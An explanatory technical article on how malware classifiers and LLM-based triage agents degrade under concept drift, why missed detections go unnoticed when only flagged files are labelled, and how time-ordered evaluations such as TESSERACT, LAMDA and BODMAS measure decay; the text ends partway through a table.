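# Unverified Agent Predictions and Rolling-Window Evaluation in Deployed Security Classifiers

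## Security classifiers, agent pipelines and concept drift

A security classifier is a program that gives each file, software package, email or alert a verdict of malicious or benign. Antivirus products, app stores and corporate security teams rely on such programs because too many items arrive for people to review. *Trident* (Saul, Chia et al., 2026) cites Microsoft's report that it blocked 4.5 million new malware files every day in 2025. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, which are files whose correct verdict has already been established. Security vendors have recently begun to use agents built on large language models as well. Both kinds of system learn from older files and then give verdicts on new ones.

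### One file through a conventional classifier

When a Windows program is downloaded, the classifier first turns it into features, which are measurable properties written as numbers. Static features come from reading the file without running it. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a public benchmark of about 3.2 million files and describes each file with 2,568 numbers. These cover fields from the file's header, the frequency of each byte value, matches against 76 text patterns and details of the digital signature.

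A trained model then converts the numbers into one score. Joyce and colleagues used LightGBM, which builds a sequence of decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The trees' combined output is the score, usually between 0 and 1.

A classifier's score becomes a verdict only when someone sets a threshold. In the experiments of *EMBER* (2018), the benchmark's first version, a threshold of 0.871 flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign files and caught about 93% of the malware. Allowing false alarms on up to 1% of benign files raised the detection rate to more than 98%. However, a 1% rate produces many false alarms when there are many benign files, and Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

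The product's settings determine what happens after the verdict. The security company Elastic offers malware protection with a "Prevent" mode, which blocks the file and raises an alert, and a "Detect" mode, which only raises the alert. According to the investigation guide in Elastic's *Malicious File*, the alert includes the score and the version of the model that produced it. An analyst then checks whether the file has a valid signature, how common it is across the organisation's machines and which process created it, and isolates the machine if these checks support the suspicion. If the score is below the threshold, the file runs and no alert appears. Elastic releases new versions of its models roughly once a month.

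A classifier can correctly identify malware and still fail to stop it if the score falls below the blocking threshold. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes such a case. On 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded FlashUtil.exe, which posed as a Flash update but was Bad Rabbit, a new piece of ransomware (malware that locks up a victim's data and demands payment). The user's antivirus program sent the file to a cloud service, where a neural network put the probability that it was malware at 81.6%. The service blocked files only at 90% or above, so the ransomware ran. Meanwhile, the service ran a copy in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. A neural network that used both these recordings and the file's static features put the probability at 90.7%. Fourteen minutes after the first download, the service blocked the file for the tenth user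 who fetched it, but nine others had already become victims.

### One file through an agent pipeline

A conventional classifier processes every file through the same steps, whereas in an agent pipeline a language model chooses the steps. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components of an agent: the model, the tools (external functions that fetch information or take actions) and the instructions (written guidelines for how the agent should behave). The model reads the material gathered so far and requests a tool, then the surrounding software runs the tool and adds its output to the material. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, an error occurs or the agent reaches a maximum number of turns. A single call to a language model that labels a text is not an agent by OpenAI's definition, because the model does not control the sequence of steps.

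Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a prototype that classifies unknown software as malicious or benign. Automated tools first identify the file's type and structure. Others reconstruct its control flow graph, a map of the order in which the parts of the program can run. The language model then analyzes the important functions one by one, calling tools such as decompilers, which turn machine code back into something a programmer can read. The system adds each result to a log of evidence, and another tool can compare the claims in the draft report with that log. The report ends with the verdict.

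Other agents review alerts that conventional tools have already raised and decide whether to escalate or dismiss them. The Security Alert Triage Agent in Microsoft Defender starts whenever a relevant alert appears. It labels false alarms as false positives and closes them, but if it judges an alert malicious, the incident stays open for an analyst. For email alerts, analysts can also correct a verdict in plain language and store the correction as a lesson, which the agent applies to similar alerts.

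Such a pipeline therefore has several parts that need updating. The model's built-in knowledge comes from training data that ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. The tools have their own versions. The instructions and any stored lessons reflect the threats people had in mind when they wrote them.

### Counting the errors

Four measures recur throughout the literature, and one example can define them all. An organisation receives 100,000 files a month, of which 1% are malicious. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

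| | Flagged as malicious | Passed as benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Benign files | 99 | 98,901 | 99,000 |
| All files | 1,049 | 98,951 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious files that the classifier flags: 950 of 1,000. One minus recall, here 5%, is the false negative rate, and it corresponds to the 50 misses. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that the classifier flags, 99 of 99,000. Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious, 950 of 1,049, or about 91%. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

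F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.93

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 99.85% in this example. A program that never flagged anything would reach 99%, so accuracy is not very informative when malware is rare.

Recall depends only on the malicious files and the false positive rate only on the benign ones. Precision and F1 depend on both groups, so they change with how common malware is. Saul and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro sandbox reports on 500 malicious and 500 benign files and asked it to classify each one. The model caught 96.2% of the malware and wrongly flagged 8.8% of the benign files, for a precision of about 92%. Applied to the 100,000 files above, the same rates would produce 962 true alarms and 8,712 false ones, for a precision of about 10%. Saul and colleagues judged the false positive rate too high for practical use because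 real feeds consist overwhelmingly of benign files.

One of the errors they examined shows where such false alarms come from. The model flagged a harmless, validly signed program partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. That behaviour can look odd in a single file, but when the researchers wrote a detection rule for it and ran the rule over 7,006 benign programs, 158 (2.3%) matched.

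The right share of malware to assume varies a lot between settings. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, collected estimates for Android apps that run from about 6% to 16%, while malware is the majority in records of programs downloaded from the internet. They use the term "spatial bias" for an unrealistic ratio of malicious to benign files in a test set. The 1% in the example is also an assumption, and a security team would have to replace it with its own figure.

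### Concept drift

Write x for a file's features and y for its correct label, malicious or benign. P_t(x, y) is the joint probability of the two at time t: how often each combination of features and label turns up in the incoming stream. Concept drift is a change in this distribution. In the notation of *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), there is drift when P_t(x, y) ≠ P_{t+1}(x, y) for some t. The joint probability factors in two ways,

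P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) × P_t(y | x) = P_t(y) × P_t(x | y),

and the usual division of drift into three parts comes from these factors.

The mix of input files, P(x), can change while the correct label for any given file stays the same. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of programs calling certain operating system functions more or less often than before. *Learning under Concept Drift* notes that such a change leaves the ideal boundary between the classes where it was. A real classifier only approximates that boundary, and does so better for some files than for others, so a change in the mix can still change its accuracy. Suppose that 90% of the malware in the running example is of a familiar kind, which the classifier catches 98% of the time, and 10% is heavily disguised, with a catch rate of 68%, which together give the recall of 95%. If the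 disguised kind grows to 30% of the malware, recall falls to 89% and the monthly misses rise from 50 to 110.

**The share of malware, P(y),** can change when attackers become more or less active, or when a new upstream filter removes some of the malware before it reaches the classifier. If the malicious share in the example halves to 0.5%, precision drops from 91% to about 83% even with the same recall and false positive rate, because there are now 475 true alarms and roughly 100 false ones.

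The correct label for a given input, P(y | x), can change over time. Barbero and colleagues describe a new malware family whose measured features look just like those of benign apps. Apps with these feature values used to be benign but are now often malicious, and the classifier still labels them benign. More training on old apps would not help, because "benign" was the correct label for those apps.

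The three kinds of change are not independent. If malware becomes rarer while malicious and benign files each look as they always did, the probability that a file with given features is malicious also falls. For example, if a feature pattern is 100 times as common in malware as in benign software, a file that shows it is malicious about half the time when 1% of files are malware, and about a third of the time when 0.5% are. Barbero and colleagues write that in practice it can be extremely difficult to say how much error each kind of change has caused. They also note that "concept drift" strictly means only a change in P(y | x), but security researchers commonly use it for all three. Elsewhere in machine learning, a change in P(y | x) is often called real drift and a change in P(x) virtual drift. The distinction matters for monitoring. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift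 Detection Methods* (2026) notes that a change in the inputs can be detected without labels, whereas a change in P(y | x) typically cannot.

Drift in malware detection is partly deliberate. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware developers often upload early versions of their programs to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, which runs a file through about 70 antivirus products, and keep changing the code until nothing detects it. Legitimate software also changes, though with no intent to deceive, as Alharbi and Syed (2026) observe in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*. When Botacin (2025) separated detection rates by class in *Malware Detection under Concept Drift*, drift among the malicious samples accounted for the overall decline. Botacin also notes that malware can change a great deal without affecting verdicts, as long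 as the change does not move it towards the classifier's boundary. Errors begin when samples cross the boundary, so movement towards it is a warning.

Drift also differs in its timing. In abrupt drift, the distribution switches from one state to another at once, as when attackers start exploiting a newly published software flaw overnight. In gradual drift, the old and new states coexist while the new one takes a growing share, as when a rewritten version of a malware family circulates alongside the original. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives the example of public transport use on workdays and weekends, and a security counterpart would be scams that return each tax season. Some researchers add incremental drift, in which the distribution itself moves smoothly from one state to the next, while others treat "incremental"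 and "gradual" as synonyms. Abrupt drift is the easiest to detect, according to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026).

### What a test score describes

Joyce and colleagues trained their classifier on files that first appeared between September 2023 and September 2024 and tested it on files from the following twelve weeks. It caught 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Every training file was older than every test file, as it should be. If researchers mix old and new files at random, the classifier trains on files newer than some of those it is tested on, and Kan and colleagues warn that even one variant of a malware family in the training data may be enough to reveal many others in the test. Even with the files in time order, the result covers only one period, the autumn of 2024.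 The 95% recall in the running example also came from a test, so the projection of 50 misses a month holds only while incoming files resemble the test files. To learn the current recall, someone has to collect files that first appeared after the last training or tuning, establish which are malicious, and measure again. This can't be fully automated because malware classification, in Microsoft's words, "lacks a computable validator", and there is no definitive check on a verdict short of expert review.

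## How wrong verdicts go unnoticed

Suppose the malware in the running example changes and the classifier's recall falls from 95% to 70%, while the number of malicious files and the false positive rate stay the same. Of the 1,000 malicious files that arrive each month, the classifier now flags 700 and misses 300, up from 50. The organisation has no record of the 250 additional misses because its analysts look only at flagged files.

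### Labels exist only for flagged files

In daily operation, labels come from reviewing alerts. The analysts open the month's 799 alerts and find 700 malicious files and 99 harmless ones. Nobody examines the other 99,201 files, which are allowed to run. The analysts can therefore fill in the "flagged" column of the table in the previous section, but the "passed" column stays blank. Precision depends only on the flagged column, so the team can compute it every month. The team cannot compute recall, because it also depends on the number of malicious files that passed.

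The numbers that the team does have cannot replace the missing one. If M is the number of malicious files, B the number of benign files, R the recall and f the false positive rate, then

alerts = R × M + f × B

precision = R × M / (R × M + f × B).

Recall appears in both formulas only as part of the product R × M. A classifier with high recall and little malware to find can therefore produce the same alerts as one with low recall and a lot of malware to find. The table compares the running example before drift with three possible later months.

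| | Before drift | Recall falls | Malware becomes rarer | Recall falls and malware becomes more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 1,000 | 1,000 | 737 | 1,357 |
| Recall | 95% | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| Alerts | 1,049 | 799 | 799 | 1,049 |
| Precision | 91% | 88% | 88% | 91% |
| Misses | 50 | 300 | 37 | 407 |

A month with 300 misses and a month with 37 look the same to the analysts. In the last column, recall has dropped by 25 points and misses have risen eightfold, but alerts and precision are the same as before the drift.

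Berruz Chungata and colleagues describe the same gap in drift detection. They report that methods based on measured performance are considered more reliable than methods that monitor input data, but that the figures they require, such as recall and F1, are generally lacking when models classify malware.

### What the dashboard shows

Alert volume changes most, dropping by 24%, when recall falls to 70% and the amount of malware stays the same. A quiet month or a new email filter upstream would have the same effect. Few teams would complain about fewer alerts, which may look like progress. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a group of cooperating language-model agents for reviewing alerts, describes security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems, as struggling with extreme alert volumes and many false alarms.

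Analyst-confirmed precision slips from about 91% to 88%. The team receives only about 185 alerts a week, so chance alone typically moves the measured precision by two points or more, and a three-point drop is easy to overlook. Precision falls slowly as recall drops because each missed file reduces both the number of true alarms and the total number of alerts. Even if recall fell to 50%, precision would still be about 83%.

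A classifier can miss most malware while most of its alerts are correct. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) trained classifiers on Android apps from 2019 and tested them, without updates, on apps from July 2020 to December 2021. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, missed 78.7% of the malware and wrongly flagged only 0.14% of the benign apps. The test set had 822 malicious and 20,106 benign apps, so these rates imply that analysts who judged the classifier by its alerts would have found it right roughly 86% of the time. On a collection of Windows files, the best classifier missed only 1.2% of the malware.

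Attackers adapt to evade detection, so drift in malware has what *MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) calls a bias towards false negatives. The extra errors caused by drift are therefore mostly in files that nobody reviews.

Model confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its own verdict, provides a little more information. In the *ADAPT* experiments, average confidence on two Android collections was consistently lower for malware than for benign apps, which Alam and colleagues attribute to the stronger drift of malware. But lower confidence on a few malware files barely changes the average over all files. The 250 newly missed files are 0.25% of the monthly total, so if the model's confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.60 on every one of them, the overall average would fall by only about 0.001. Confidence can also be misleading for a single file. In the *MORPH* experiments,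 correct verdicts usually had higher probabilities than wrong ones, but some wrong verdicts had high probabilities too.

Wrong verdicts don't affect uptime. The classifier returns a verdict on each of the 300 missed files as quickly as on any other, and the logs show no errors. The same applies to an agent that calls all its tools successfully and then reaches the wrong conclusion.

This one-sided feedback also affects how people adjust the system. Analysts complain about false alarms because they have to handle them, which gives engineers a reason to raise the threshold. In the 2018 *EMBER* experiments, recall was about five points lower at the higher threshold. A team that made such a change would notice the drop in false alarms but not the rise in misses.

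### What an agent's own checks can establish

An agent that reviews alerts can dismiss malware that the classifier caught. Suppose it handles the 799 alerts, correctly dismissing 90% of the false ones and wrongly dismissing 5% of the real ones. The analysts then receive about 675 alerts, of which 665 are malicious. The precision they see rises to almost 99%, while the share of all malware that reaches them falls to 66.5%. If analysts rarely reopen dismissed alerts, most of their corrections will concern harmless files that the agent escalated. An agent that stores such corrections as lessons, as Microsoft's triage agent can, would then mostly learn to dismiss more.

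Developers have tried to make agents check their own work, and for some tasks a program can test the result. An agent that searches for software flaws can try its attack on a test machine and see whether it works. There is no such test for a malware verdict, a problem Microsoft describes as the lack of a "computable validator". Many behaviours, such as protections against reverse engineering, do not clearly show whether a program is malicious.

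Microsoft's Project Ire has a validator, but it only checks the agent's report against the log of evidence, with the help of statements from expert reverse engineers. In one of Microsoft's examples, the agent correctly judged a program that shuts down antivirus software to be malicious, but mistook one of its functions for a defence against debugging. The validator marked that claim as unsupported, and the developers later fixed the problem by updating the decompiler rules.

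The verdict can also be wrong when every claim in the report is correct. For example, a program might download its harmful part only after a week, or only on computers in one country. The agent reports that the program opens a window, saves its settings and contacts a server for updates. All of this matches the evidence, so the validator accepts the report and the agent passes the file as benign. A second model that reads the same report and evidence would probably reach the same verdict.

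Wrong benign verdicts are particularly likely to go unnoticed. A reviewer can check a malicious verdict by inspecting what the agent found, such as a function that terminates antivirus processes. With a benign verdict, the reviewer has no such finding to inspect, and the agent may have found nothing harmful only because its search was incomplete. Microsoft's *Project Ire* describes its validator as a way to keep the agent from claiming more than its evidence supports. This should help against false alarms but offers little protection against misses. In a test on nearly 4,000 difficult files, the prototype had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.26.

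### Retraining on unverified verdicts

Wrong verdicts do more damage if they become training data. When no correct labels are available, developers can retrain a classifier on its own verdicts about new files, which researchers call pseudo-labels. In the running example, the 300 missed files would enter the training data as benign software, and the retrained classifier would pass similar files with more confidence. Researchers call this self-poisoning or confirmation bias. It also makes confidence unreliable as a warning sign, because the classifier may become more certain as it gets worse.

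The usual precaution is to keep only the verdicts in which the model is very confident. This removes many doubtful labels but keeps the mistakes the model was confident about.

DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, uses five linear models that vote on each new app. It treats their weighted vote as the correct label and updates any model that strays too far from the group to match. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) started with 6,286 apps from 2011 and reported an F1 of 95.27%, which declined by only 1.06% a year on average over the next five years without any new correct labels.

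However, about half of the apps in their dataset were malware, whereas published estimates for Android in practice are below a fifth. This proportion affects how accurate the pseudo-labels are. If a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign apps, 95% of its "malicious" labels are correct when half of all apps are malicious, but only 67% are correct when a tenth are. In the second case, a third of the apps the detector then trains on as malware are harmless.

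In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) repeated the evaluation of DroidEvolver after removing sources of bias. They found that performance soon declined as the model "poisons itself", and they built a more robust version called DroidEvolver++. In *MORPH*, Alam and colleagues tested DroidEvolver++ on Android apps from 2020 and 2021, with and without its self-updates. The updates lowered F1 by a further 2.65%, and the average F1 was 23.3%. Most of the weakness therefore came from the linear models, which performed poorly on the newer apps even without updates.

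The *ADAPT* experiments allow a broader comparison. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, on five collections. XGBoost, like LightGBM, builds a sequence of decision trees.

| Test data | XGBoost, never updated | DroidEvolver++, self-training | XGBoost with ADAPT, self-training | XGBoost, retrained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–2021 | 44.9 | 34.7 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Android apps, 2013–2018 | 66.5 | 42.3 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
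| Windows files, 2020 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Windows files, 2018 | 92.3 | 76.9 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files, 2012 | 97.9 | 60.8 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

On all five collections, DroidEvolver++ did worse than the unchanged XGBoost model, though some of the difference again reflects the type of model. ADAPT, Alam and colleagues' method, did better than the unchanged model on all five. It sets separate confidence thresholds for malicious and benign pseudo-labels, because malware drifts more, and it trains the model in a way that makes its probabilities more realistic. *LFreeDA* (2025), which deals with Windows malware, avoids repeated rounds of self-training. Self-training can therefore help, although on the two Android collections it recovered only part of the performance that correct labels did.

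An operator without correct labels would have trouble telling which of these outcomes was happening. An adaptive random forest, another self-training method in the *ADAPT* experiments, failed in two opposite ways. On the Windows files from 2018, it flagged 91.8% of the benign files, which any user would have noticed at once. On the PDF files, it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the benign files but missed 80% of the malware, compared with 3.3% for an ordinary random forest that never updated. The counts in the PDF test set imply that more than 99% of the adaptive forest's alerts were correct.

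The successful methods also relied on fresh labels during development. For the Android collections, Alam and colleagues tuned their settings on six months of correctly labelled apps collected after the training period. According to the *MORPH* study, self-training is also limited when malware changes abruptly. If the model mislabels every sample of a new family, it has no correct pseudo-labels to learn from, and people have to label some samples by hand.

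### Analysts who follow the recommendation

Human labels help catch wrong verdicts only if the analyst reaches a judgement independently. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working security operations centre that gathers evidence on an alert and drafts the report, while the analyst makes the final decision. Two researchers on the team first used it for their own work, until they felt comfortable relying on its output to close tickets. Experienced analysts then used it voluntarily for four months, with instructions to treat its output as decision support. Despite these precautions, the analyst still starts from evidence the agent selected and a report it wrote, and so may overlook whatever the agent overlooked.

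Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research from aviation and task monitoring in which users missed problems that a system had failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. People also show this bias when working with AI, including in medical diagnosis, but its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the users are. The size of the effect in security teams is largely unknown. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that analysts respond to a model's accuracy and to how it presents its confidence, but that few studies examine how such signals affect their decisions.

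Even moderate deference to the agent makes it look more accurate than it is. Suppose analysts accept a share a of the agent's verdicts without checking them and judge the rest correctly. If the agent's true error rate is e, the error rate in the records is (1 − a) × e. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time therefore appears to be wrong 1% of the time if analysts accept 80% of its verdicts unchecked. In the running example after drift, if analysts accepted half of the alerts without checking, they would record about half of the 99 false alarms as malicious. The recorded precision would then be about 94%, higher than before the drift.

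Records of analysts' actions may be used to train the next system. *CORTEX* describes AACT, a tool that learns from analysts' past actions to close benign alerts automatically and escalate critical ones. If the analysts had been following another automated system, such a tool would learn that system's mistakes as if they were human judgements.

### Misses that surface later

Missed malware can come to light later. Ransomware is obvious to its victims, customers report stolen data, and other antivirus products eventually detect a file that the classifier passed. A team that investigates such a case gets a reliable label and can search for related files. How useful these labels are depends on how quickly they arrive and which kinds of malware they cover.

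*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises over 500,000 hours of incident investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response company, in 2025. The median dwell time, the time between an attacker's entry and its discovery, was 14 days. For espionage, and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had infiltrated a company, the median was 122 days. These figures cover whole intrusions, many of which involve no misclassified file, and exclude intrusions that nobody discovered. The victims themselves found the first evidence in 52% of cases.

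The information that would explain a miss can also be deleted before anyone discovers the miss. Kutscher reports that intruders using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (malware that gives attackers hidden access), remained in networks for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for 90. An organisation that keeps logs for only 90 days can no longer see how such attackers got in by the time it discovers them, and a verdict from the time of entry may be gone too.

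Antivirus consensus can be slow too. Cyber Security News describes GhostPenguin, a Linux backdoor that no product on VirusTotal detected for more than four months from 7 July 2025. Its discoverers found it by using AI tools to go through samples with zero detections. The Hacker News (2025) reported on Plague, another Linux backdoor, which evaded detection for a year although several samples were on VirusTotal. Both cases made the news because they were extreme, so they do not indicate a typical delay.

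Consensus is also weakest on new malware, which matters most for drift. *Mitigating Emergent Malware Label Noise in DNN Based Android Malware Detection* attributes one kind of labelling error to new Android variants that VirusTotal overlooks. A team that treats every file without detections as harmless would therefore mislabel some of the files its own classifier is likely to miss. When *Maat* (2020) examined VirusTotal, the service did not automatically rescan stored apps, so old results stayed the same until someone requested a new scan.

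Incidents can still reveal a sharp decline. If 2% of misses came to light, the organisation in the example would hear of about one miss a month before the drift and six a month afterwards, though perhaps months late. But six known misses could be 2% of 300 or 12% of 50, and the team would need independent labels for a random sample of the files its classifier passed to tell which.

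## How malware classifiers decay after training

A security team cannot see its classifier's misses as they happen, but researchers can simulate deployment using old files whose labels have had time to settle. They train a classifier on the earliest files and test it month by month on the rest, which shows how it would have performed if it had been deployed and never updated. Recall usually falls substantially in these tests, while false alarms stay fairly rare. The size of the fall depends on the type of file, the years covered and the design of the test.

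### Conditions for a fair test

One of the three conditions Kan and colleagues set is that every training file must be older than every test file, which makes the test time-ordered. Many published results instead come from ten-fold cross-validation, in which researchers shuffle the files into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. The classifier therefore trains on relatives of almost all the malware in the test.

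The malicious and benign files in each test period must also come from the same months. Researchers often get malware from one archive and benign apps from another, and the dates may not match. If the malware is from 2013 and the benign apps are from 2016, a classifier can separate the two by looking for system functions that Android added in between, so its score is a poor measure of how well it recognises malware. Mismatched dates can raise or lower the score. In the first version of *TESSERACT*, from 2019, they raised the F1 of Drebin, an Android malware classifier, from 0.58 to 0.77. In the 2024 version, which covers more years, they lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30.

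Finally, the share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in practice, which Kan and colleagues put at about 10% for Android. They trained one version of Drebin mostly on malware and tested it on later apps. Its F1 was 0.80 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.39 when 10% were, because precision falls as malware becomes rarer.

A classifier tested over 48 months has 48 scores. To compare classifiers, Kan and colleagues condense them into one number, the Area Under Time (AUT):

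AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2, with k running from 1 to N − 1.

Here f(k) is the value of a measure such as F1 in period k, and N is the number of periods. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring periods and then averages the results, so a perfect classifier has an AUT of 1. Suppose that F1 is 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 in four successive months:

- months 1 and 2: (0.95 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.925
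- months 2 and 3: (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.850
- months 3 and 4: (0.80 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.700
- AUT = (0.925 + 0.850 + 0.700) / 3 = 0.825

F1 has fallen to 0.60 and is dropping faster every month, although the AUT of 0.825 looks respectable. A classifier that stayed at 0.825 would have the same AUT, and so would one that improved from 0.60 to 0.95. The formula also gives the first and last months half the weight of the others, although the last month is the best indicator of future performance. Kan and colleagues acknowledge that AUT can hide performance in individual periods, and they let users compute it over shorter windows. They also prefer to score each month separately, because a score for all files since deployment obscures recent changes.

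AUT gives each period the same weight however few files it contains. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) object to this in *EXE-Bench*, a comparison of 30 detectors for Windows malware. In their example, one period has 2 files and an F1 of 0, and the next has 100 files and an F1 of 0.8. The AUT is 0.4, although the classifier did well on nearly all the files. They instead weight each period's F1 by its number of files, which gives 0.78. This makes the score less sensitive to noise in small samples, but the number of files in a research collection may reflect how people gathered it more than what users encountered. In their data, the last of ten periods contains 18,864 of about 43,500 files, so it has more than two fifths of the weight.

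### Android apps from 2014 to 2018

For the 2024 study, Kan and colleagues took 259,230 apps dated January 2014 to December 2018 from AndroZoo, a public archive. Roughly 10% of each month's apps are malware. The researchers trained two classifiers, Drebin and DeepDrebin, on the apps from 2014 and tested them without updates on apps from the following 48 months. Drebin lists an app's permissions, system functions and other static features, gives each one a weight and adds up the weights. DeepDrebin feeds the same features into a neural network.

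| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold split, F1 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2015, AUT of F1 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016, AUT of F1 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017, AUT of F1 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018, AUT of F1 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All 48 months, AUT of F1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The random split thus overstated the four-year result by about 0.35. Drebin's AUT was already 0.10 below the random split in the first three months of 2015, at 0.75, and fell to 0.14 by the last three months of 2018. The 2019 version, which used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, also found lower scores in time-ordered tests. Drebin scored 0.91 in a random split and 0.58 in a time-ordered test, and MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another, scored 0.83 and 0.32.

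Over the four years, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and raised 3,201 false alarms, even though there were about nine times as many benign apps as malicious ones. For the first two years its precision stayed roughly level while its recall fell, as one would expect when most errors are misses.

Changing the model or the training mix made little difference. The 2019 study had suggested that neural networks age more slowly, and DeepDrebin did have an advantage in 2016, but that advantage disappeared over the full four years. Kan and colleagues also tried training Drebin on 55% malware instead of 10%. This cut the misses from 13,251 to 10,409 but raised the false alarms from 3,201 to 12,053, and the AUT rose only from 0.50 to 0.51.

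### Windows and PDF files

Kan and colleagues found weaker drift outside Android. They trained a classifier on Windows files from the first three months of 2017, using the EMBER collections, and tested it on the next 21 months. The AUT was 0.80. F1 declined after January 2018 and then levelled off. Part of the decline occurred because EMBER's creators deliberately chose malware for 2018 that was harder to detect. The AUT for PDF files was 0.97. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows changes more slowly than Android and that the PDF format hardly changes at all.

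The PDF result is weak evidence of stability because the collection covers only 14 weeks in 2012, ten of them for testing. Kan and colleagues concede that this may be too short for drift to show. Drebin's AUT was also nearly constant during its first nine months (0.75, 0.74 and 0.74 in successive quarters) before it began to decline.

Longer gaps produce larger losses on Windows too. Ponte and colleagues trained their detectors on EMBER files from 2017 or earlier and tested them on files from another collection, dated 2019 to 2022. The best detector, a series of decision trees that used the EMBER features, had an F1 of 0.99 on held-out files from the original collection and 0.78 on the later files. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, fell from 0.99 to 0.52. The two would have looked about equally good at the time of deployment. However, some of the drop in scores comes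 from the random split of the original files and from the change of collection.

In the later years, the best detectors' scores rose and fell from one four-month period to the next rather than declining steadily. Ponte and colleagues attribute this variation partly to small samples and unreliable dates.

### A million apps over twelve years

The largest test of this kind is also on Android. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,008,381 apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, for which AndroZoo had no usable entries. They trained four types of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for a baseline test, and tested the classifiers on all later years without updating them. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which had the highest baseline F1.

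| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 and December 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The other three classifiers declined in the same way, with F1 between 42% and 48% for 2018 to 2025. The false positive rate fell while the miss rate rose, so the old classifier flagged a smaller share of both benign and malicious apps. Haque and colleagues think the false positive rate stayed low because benign apps behaved more consistently over time.

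The baseline is slightly too generous because the classifiers were tested on apps from December 2013 after training on apps from 2014. About 37% of the apps in the collection are malware, because Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps to include more malware families. This proportion affects precision but not the miss rate. At the average rates for 2018 to 2025, about 94% of alerts would be correct with 37% malware, but only about 75% with the 10% that Kan and colleagues consider realistic.

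The multi-year averages hide large variation. The standard deviation of LightGBM's F1, over years and repeated runs, was 27 to 28 percentage points in both later periods. F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat in 2019 to 2022 and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. Nobody had updated the classifier, so the recovery must have come from the apps, which were closer to the training data in those years. A good result in one year therefore does not guarantee a good result in the next, and a classifier's age alone does not predict how well it works.

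Haque and colleagues ran a similar test on an older Android collection, API Graph, training on apps from 2012. LightGBM's F1 fell from 86% in 2013 to 67% in 2014, then stayed near that level, averaging 68% from 2015 to 2018. The two collections differ in size, features and mix of families, and neither curve would have helped a team predict the other.

### New families and changed old ones

A classifier can miss malware because the malware's family did not exist at training time, or because a family in the training data has since changed. Saul and colleagues separated these two causes using BODMAS, a public collection of Windows files that gives each file's first appearance and each malicious file's family. As a baseline for a system that also uses a language model, they trained a series of decision trees on EMBER's static features, using files dated September 2019 or earlier. They tuned the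 threshold to a false positive rate of 0.1% on the October 2019 files, then left the classifier unchanged until September 2020.

The table gives its miss rates in selected months. The last column averages the two miss rates, weighted by the share of malware from new families.

| Month | Missed, known families | Missed, new families | Share of malware from new families | Missed, all malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
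| October 2019 | 3.6% | 50.3% | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| January 2020 | 3.8% | 34.4% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| April 2020 | 2.9% | 10.2% | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| June 2020 | 4.8% | 8.2% | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| July 2020 | 11.1% | 7.5% | 23.2% | 10.3% |
| August 2020 | 14.4% | 18.5% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| September 2020 | 15.3% | 27.0% | 15.1% | 17.1% |

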